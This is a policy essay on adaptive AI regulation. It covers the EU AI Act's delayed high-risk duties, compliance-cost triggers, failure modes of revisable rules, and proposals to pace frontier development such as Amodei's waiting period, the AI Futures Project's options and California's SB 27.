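The high-risk duties were officially postponed because the standards did not exist, which is a good reason and one anyone can check. A company told to make its system "accurate", with no agreed way to measure accuracy, will spend a lot on lawyers and may protect nobody. But this is evidence about the rule's cost, not about the danger it addresses. Nothing in the amending law suggests that biased hiring software had turned out to be less harmful than legislators believed in 2024. The standards were also missing because the public side was late, which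 is awkward because a government that wants to avoid a duty can always fail to prepare for it.

Missing standards can't explain everything in the package. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they need only take measures to support this. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, overlooks this change when it states that nothing already in force was rolled back. The Commission justified softening the duty by citing the burden on companies, particularly small ones. It had received 718 responses in one round of consultation and 513 in another, but people who answer a consultation on simplifying rules are not a random sample of those the rules affect.

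The order of events also points to pressure. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the text of a Council announcement, the simplification campaign began with a call by EU leaders in October 2024, after two reports on Europe's weak competitiveness. The first duties under the AI Act began to apply four months later, so the wish to lighten EU rules in general came before any experience with the Act's.

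The revision also made the Act stricter. The ban on AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent was not in the Commission's proposal. Parliament and the Council added it because such apps had spread since 2024, and the amending law ties the change to the Act's requirement to keep its list of bans under review. The AI Office gained more detailed powers to inspect and fine. If lobbying alone had driven the revision, it would probably only have loosened the Act.

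The Commission did no impact assessment, on the grounds that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". This is hard to accept, because it could have compared a delay of 8 months with one of 16, or considered starting the duties on time and suspending the fines. It estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million, but did not estimate the harm to people during the delay.

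The decision to delay looks mostly like adaptation, but the length of the delay is unexplained, and the EU seems to have softened the duties more because of pressure. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, the missing standards were not the real reason for the delay.

### Starting a duty when compliance is cheap

The Commission's abandoned trigger resembles a more general proposal from the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) suggest an *automatability trigger*, under which some duties would start only once AI can do most of the work of complying with them. Unlike most triggers, which depend on whether a model has become dangerous, this one depends on whether compliance has become affordable, so it protects innovation directly. O'Keefe and Frazier agree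 on this proposal even though they place themselves on opposite sides of the argument over regulating AI.

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI systems to test other models, watch for security incidents, write reports and answer regulators' questions at a fraction of today's price. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, predicts that the cost of complying with most regulation will fall almost to nothing. O'Keefe and Frazier are more cautious, because data centres still need guards, some tests need human testers, and software can't shorten a required six-month wait before developers publish weights.

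To show how a statute might work, they imagine a law against exporting the weights of models that would make a novice 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen. At present, finding out whether a model is covered takes expensive human experts, which a large company can afford and a small one may not. The law would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated test existed that

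- wrongly flags no more than 1% of harmless models and misses no more than 1% of dangerous ones;
- is available to every company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model;
- explains its result clearly enough for a person to check.

If a law takes effect only once a cheap test is available, it can cover every developer, whereas exempting small companies leaves them free to release dangerous models. Passing the law in advance also gives software firms a reason to build the test, because they know it will have customers.

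The main weakness, which O'Keefe and Frazier admit, is that the dangerous capability may arrive before the cheap test does. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen in 2027 and the test is ready in 2029, the law, which waits for the test, takes effect two years too late. They also concede that officials would find it hard to measure how much a tool saves, and that someone could misuse an automated test for pathogen skills to train a model in those skills.

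The accuracy requirement in their example would be a serious obstacle. To be 95% confident that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an official would need to try it on about 300 known dangerous models and see no misses. Nobody has 300. Developers could produce variants of a few dangerous models, but success on those would show only that the test recognises those variants. Read strictly, the condition might never be met. Read loosely, it leaves the starting date to one official's discretion. (The percentages are only illustrations, and a drafter could choose easier ones.)

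Incentives to build a working test are also mixed. Software firms would profit from one, but the AI developers best able to build it would hasten their own regulation by doing so. For a frontier developer, the largest burden of a rule is usually the delay to a release, which cheaper paperwork barely affects.

Most of these problems shrink if the statute sets a latest date for the duty to begin, as the Commission's trigger did, or starts the duty at the first clear sign of danger if that comes sooner. With such a limit, the idea suits duties that are useful but not urgent, such as detailed reporting by small developers, though it is a poor way to time protection against irreversible harm.

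### How adaptive rules fail

The simplest failure is a review that never happens or changes nothing. The American Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common pollutants every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in the air in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it made the limit ten times stricter after a court had ordered it to complete a review. If no one had been able to sue, the old limit might have lasted longer. The amended AI Act contains a modest safeguard of this type. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act against a system it supervises, the Office should say within four months whether it will, or explain why not.

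Revision also creates uncertainty and can put companies that prepare early at a disadvantage. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records that the official text appeared on 24 July, nine days before the high-risk duties would have started. By then, a careful company had paid to comply with rules that no longer applied that summer, while a rival that had gambled on a delay had saved its money. Both will remember this in 2027, and if enough companies wait to prepare, their lack of preparation will become an argument for another postponement.

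Every revision is also an opportunity for *capture*, in which the companies under a rule come to control it. They know the technology best and have the most to gain from changing the rule. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes work on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that when nobody knows how many fish can safely be caught, political pressure favours the more optimistic estimates, and the fishery declines. Revising an AI threshold often would give the same pressure more chances to work. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, adds that companies learn to design products around legal categories, so compliance can rise while the harm moves somewhere less visible. Paz offers no data, but a developer just above a compute threshold has a clear incentive to train its next model just below it.

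Finally, revision may not keep pace with the technology. The EU treated its postponement as urgent, but it still took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. If the length of tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, it grows about fourfold in that time. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes reviewing controls every three or six months, with stricter controls that activate automatically when a warning sign appears. The automatic controls matter more than the frequent reviews, because a quarterly review is of little use if the reviewers then need a year to change anything. Xavier's framework has not been tested in practice.

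Reducing one of these failures can worsen the others, because faster revision creates more uncertainty for companies and more openings for lobbyists. A legislature can ease this conflict by fixing the revision procedure and leaving only a few things open to change, such as a number or a list of tests. A company can plan for a threshold that officials reset every January by a published method, even though it doesn't know next year's figure.

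### A checklist

A law with a review clause may still be fixed in practice. The questions below help show whether it is, and the right-hand column gives the answers for the AI Act's compute threshold.

| Question | The AI Act's compute threshold |
|---|---|
| Does a named body have to decide by a set date? | The Commission must act "when necessary", with no date |
| What happens if it does nothing? | The figure stays at 10²⁵ and covers fewer of the dangerous models as algorithms improve |
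| Who supplies the evidence? | Mostly developers, with a scientific panel that can raise alarms |
| Is revision faster than the change it responds to? | Doubtful, with three to six months for objections alone |
| Can officials tighten the rule as easily as loosen it? | Yes, by the same procedure |
| Can anyone force a decision? | Hard, because the Commission judges what is necessary |
| If the rule proves too weak, can people undo what it allowed? | Not if a developer has published the weights |

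The second and last questions matter most. If a rule weakens when no one acts, and what it allows can't be undone, the power to revise it later offers little protection, so legislators should make the first version stricter than their best guess of what is needed.

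## Limiting the pace of development without a trigger

A pace limit restrains development from its first day and loosens only if someone acts, whereas a compute threshold protects people less each year if nobody updates it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit and Gan's plan for safety research are theoretical versions of such a limit. By the end of 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, a group of forecasters and a California senator had proposed practical ones.

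### Amodei's principles for legislation

Amodei's November essay outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, examine the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the danger to the public is unacceptable.
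3. Outside evaluators work inside each company, with roughly the access that employees have.
4. A company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
5. An agency blocks models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period is the clearest pace limit on this list because it applies to every model that is much stronger, even if nobody has seen a warning sign. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

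Blocking models at set levels of capability is more like an if-then commitment with the government as judge. In September, Amodei had also considered capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that he now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Amodei also wants any federal law to let states go further in most areas. He adds, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued.

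### How a wait slows self-improvement

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. A simple example shows why the comparison is apt. Suppose AI does all the research, and the speed of research is proportional to the capability of the model doing it. Without a wait, capability grows at a steady rate, *k*. With a wait of *L* months, the research depends on the model of *L* months ago, and the growth rate falls to *g*, where

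*g* = *k* × e^(−*gL*)

The table shows the effect of a two-month wait.

| Time for capability to double without a wait | With a two-month wait | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.2 months | 1.3 times |
| 1 month | 2 months | 2 times |
| Half a month | 1.4 months | 2.7 times |

The wait slows AI development more when AI is improving itself faster, and it does so without anyone having to detect the acceleration first. A fixed delay before each product release would not have this effect, because companies could use the new model for research in the meantime.

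The actual proposal, a 60-to-90-day wait, is forecast to cause only modest delays. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimates. If the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

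Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a similar figure for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The delay is short because researchers carry on with the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly weaker than the newest. On these estimates, a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, so the agency's power to lengthen it matters more than the opening figure. (Both estimates come from one model with wide uncertainty, so their agreement is weak confirmation.)

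### What Anthropic did by itself

Anthropic adopted a version of the wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security. Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and protect its weights from theft. Parekh reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens it had already moved. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

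The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can use what its researchers learn in the meantime when it trains the model. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over the research. Lifland estimates that it would then postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of white-collar work by about four weeks.

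These figures measure only delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, people will be safer even if the next dangerous capability arrives on nearly the same date. But nobody outside the company has measured that benefit.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50. Unimpressed, he revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He wants the car to stop. But a voluntary wait will probably always be short, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, and a company that waits alone loses part of its lead. Amodei's own figure for the law is at least four times the one Anthropic accepted for itself.

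### The AI Futures Project's options

In August, a week after the employees' statement, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which describes four ways for the American government to slow development. Lifland and colleagues spent less than a week on the four options and call them tentative.

| Option | What companies would have to do | What officials would have to check | Main difficulty |
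|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop improving their most capable models, including internal ones | That computing power goes only to running existing models for customers | It is a stopgap, and someone must decide when to end it |
| Reserved computing power | Use at least, say, 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | How each company divides its computing power | Better algorithms can still speed up progress |
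| Lag on research models | Do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps 9 months earlier | Which model does which work | Research use can resemble ordinary use |
| Monthly risk cap | Keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below, say, 1% a month | Outside assessors' estimates of the risk | The estimates are subjective |

Reserving 70% for customers and 25% for safety would leave 5% for everything else, including research that makes models more capable. Lifland and colleagues would make companies publish nearly all the code and results from their safety share. Under Gan's plan, a company could hide valuable capabilities research in that share. Publication would leave it little reason to do so, because rivals could read the research, and auditors would not have to judge the purpose of each experiment.

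Lifland and colleagues considered the risk cap the best system if officials ran it well, because companies could advance quickly whenever they had strong evidence of safety. But they warned that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse it more easily than the other systems. Their example cap of 1% a month is not especially strict, since a constant risk at that level adds up to about 11% over a year.

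The forecasters recommended starting with the simplest option and moving to more demanding ones. By December they disagreed with Amodei about which approach to use now. He prefers thresholds based on how safe a model is, while they think caps on computing power for research are more promising. A cap slows careful and careless research equally, but an auditor can check it from records of computer use. A threshold needs safety tests that do not yet work reliably, so the forecasters have the better case for the next year or two.

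### California's SB 27

On 7 December, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which combines a cap on research computing power with a lag. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets out its provisions, and Newsweek adds that developers would report monthly.

| Provision | What the bill says |
|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations |
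| Research cap | From 1 April 2027, a maximum share of computing power for training, experiments and research agents; percentage left blank |
| Deployment lag | From 1 April 2027, a wait before a company uses a new frontier model for AI research; length left blank |
| Official powers | From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services can limit progress in other ways or set a minimum share for safety |
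| Reports | Monthly figures on how companies divide their computing power, with compulsory independent checks from October 2028 |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million or a percentage of global revenue (left blank), whichever is greater, per violation per day |

The lag starts at the last change to a model's weights, so further training restarts it. During the lag, the company can test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety work.

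A cap that limits research to a share of a company's computing power weakens as the company grows. Suppose a company has a million chips and uses 600,000 of them for research. A 30% cap would cut that to 300,000, but if the company doubled its chips within a year, the same cap would allow 600,000 again. Even buying chips to serve customers would let the company do more research. Officials would have to lower the percentage regularly or also set a fixed limit. Mowshowitz reports that even a supporter of the bill's other provisions has doubts about fractional caps.

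Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 could gain a year or so, an estimate they call quite optimistic. They support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but they list many loopholes. The most serious is that both limits exempt models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, they become about 3.8 times more efficient in nine months. A new model just below that threshold could then match a nine-month-old one that took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and its developer could use it for research immediately. Start-ups could also do research with a large developer's newest model, and the results might get back to that developer.

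Independent checks of the reports would not become compulsory until 18 months after the cap began, and companies could choose how to count their own operations. Only the Attorney General, currently Rob Bonta, could bring a case. Bonta sponsors the bill and has already sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

The legislature begins its main work on SB 27 on 4 January 2027. New California laws usually take effect the following January, but a bill can start sooner with an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). SB 27 would therefore probably need two-thirds support within three months to start on time. On the usual schedule it would start in January 2028, but the forecasters who analysed the bill mostly expect AI to match the best human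 AI researchers during 2027.

SB 11, another bill in the package, is more restrictive than Becker's. It would impose a moratorium, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as temporary and aimed at self-improving AI.

### Defining self-improvement in law

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, objects that a government cannot ban or pause recursive self-improvement until it defines the term. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, asks whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. Amodei accepts that self-improvement is a broad spectrum. For years, AI companies have used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data.

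A waiting period avoids part of this problem. An inspector has to determine only how old a model is and whether the company used it for capabilities research, not whether the company has reached self-improvement. The model's age is on record, but its use is harder to classify. For example, engineers might ask a new model to fix a fault that is slowing both a safety experiment and a training run. Lifland and colleagues find SB 27's definition good but somewhat vague. The law could treat mixed uses as capabilities research, which would be easier to enforce but would delay some safety work.

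The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested a simpler rule, that companies must release a model publicly before using it for their own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears that a company in a hurry to use a dangerous model internally would then have a reason to release it to everyone. Lorica objects to proposals for three to nine months of public use before internal use, because ordinary customers may never reveal what a model would do with access to a company's research tools and training systems. However, Lorica considers a short delay for safety testing a reasonable compromise.

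### A rival that keeps going

If the United States slows down, China may catch up. According to an estimate Parekh attributes to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If Chinese companies kept their pace, a 126-day delay would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead.

If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies might slow down too. They learn partly from American companies, and Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American progress would leave them weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If China slowed by half as much as the United States, a 126-day delay would shorten the American lead by only 63 days. Amodei adds that the United States can restrain China in other ways, particularly by controlling chip exports, and has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

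This is a good answer for a delay of a few months, but it fails if safety requires much longer, as Lifland believes it does. He thinks reducing the danger to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

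A government could adjust the limit to the size of its lead, shortening the wait when a rival came close. But it would then need reliable estimates of the rival's progress, and American companies would have a reason to exaggerate that progress.

### Rules proposed by the companies they bind

Some critics distrust the proposals because of their source. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that every part of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and about to go public. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, similarly wrote that slowing down might be sincere and still strategically useful to the leading companies. When Anthropic earlier suggested a global way to slow AI, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine.

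Motives are hard to establish, but we can ask who would gain from each rule. A waiting period should hurt the leading company most, because that company has the newest model and loses the most by not using it. Mowshowitz similarly argues that SB 27 puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, because its main restrictions apply only to frontier companies. A cap on the share of computing power used for research would favour companies with many customers, since they could keep a large research programme within the cap.

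The suspicion is strongest for thresholds tied to safety, the kind Amodei prefers. They would reward the company with the best evidence that its models were safe, and Anthropic has invested heavily in producing such evidence. A good rule probably should reward good evidence of safety, but Anthropic should not decide what evidence is good enough.

Karpf's main objection is that the industry should not design its own supervision at all. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to accept them. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earned, many would eventually apply for jobs there.

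The November essay partly meets this objection, because Amodei now asks for a law and an agency that could stop a training run. OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh notes that it includes no role for government and no means of enforcement. SB 27 puts legislators and a public office in charge, which is a better answer to Karpf. But a California emergency office would set the pace of a technology used worldwide, mostly by people who cannot vote in California. Congress would have a stronger claim to make the decision, if it were willing to.

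### Benefits that arrive later

Customers could use a new model immediately under both SB 27 and Amodei's proposed wait. A cap on research might lower prices for a time, because companies would have more computing power for serving customers. But people would lose earlier access to the better models that faster research would have produced, along with any medicines or discoveries those models made possible.

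The earlier example about waiting gives a rough way to compare this loss with the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would do as much harm as losing 100 years of AI's benefits. Delaying those benefits by 126 days would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.35 percentage points. Someone who thinks the total risk is smaller than that should reject even a 60-day wait. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% only needs to believe that four extra months of safety work would remove about 1/29 of it. Nobody has shown that the extra work would do this, and a company could spend the time on something else. A law could guard against that by requiring a minimum share for safety research, as SB 27 would let officials do.

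### The numbers that remain

The drafters of a pace limit still have to set numbers that define how long companies must wait, which models are "significantly" stronger, and how much computing power may go to research. SB 27 leaves its two most important figures blank, and its 10²⁵ compute threshold will become outdated, as any other would.

To adjust the limit, officials also need to measure how fast AI is improving. In November, OpenAI and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and OpenAI thinks it reflects a broad range of abilities.

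In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan raised three objections. First, reinforcement learning has made models much more capable with almost no change in this measure. Second, a company could appear to be within the limit by making its figure look worse without weakening the model. Third, if a law restricted only pretraining, companies would do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Kaplan still considers the measure far better than training compute. The companies' figures cannot yet be compared directly, however, because they use different data. A regulator would do better to combine the measure with a broad index of test scores, which companies can also manipulate, but less easily.

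Changing the limit brings back part of the trigger problem. An agency that wanted to lengthen the wait from 60 days to 180 because research had accelerated would have to prove the acceleration, and METR's benchmark estimates could not establish whether Anthropic's pace had doubled. Officials would face the same pressure to hold off until they had better evidence, and lobbyists would ask them to shorten the wait each time a rival released a strong model. But if the agency hesitated too long, the 60-day wait would still be in force, whereas an agency that missed a trigger would have no limit at all.
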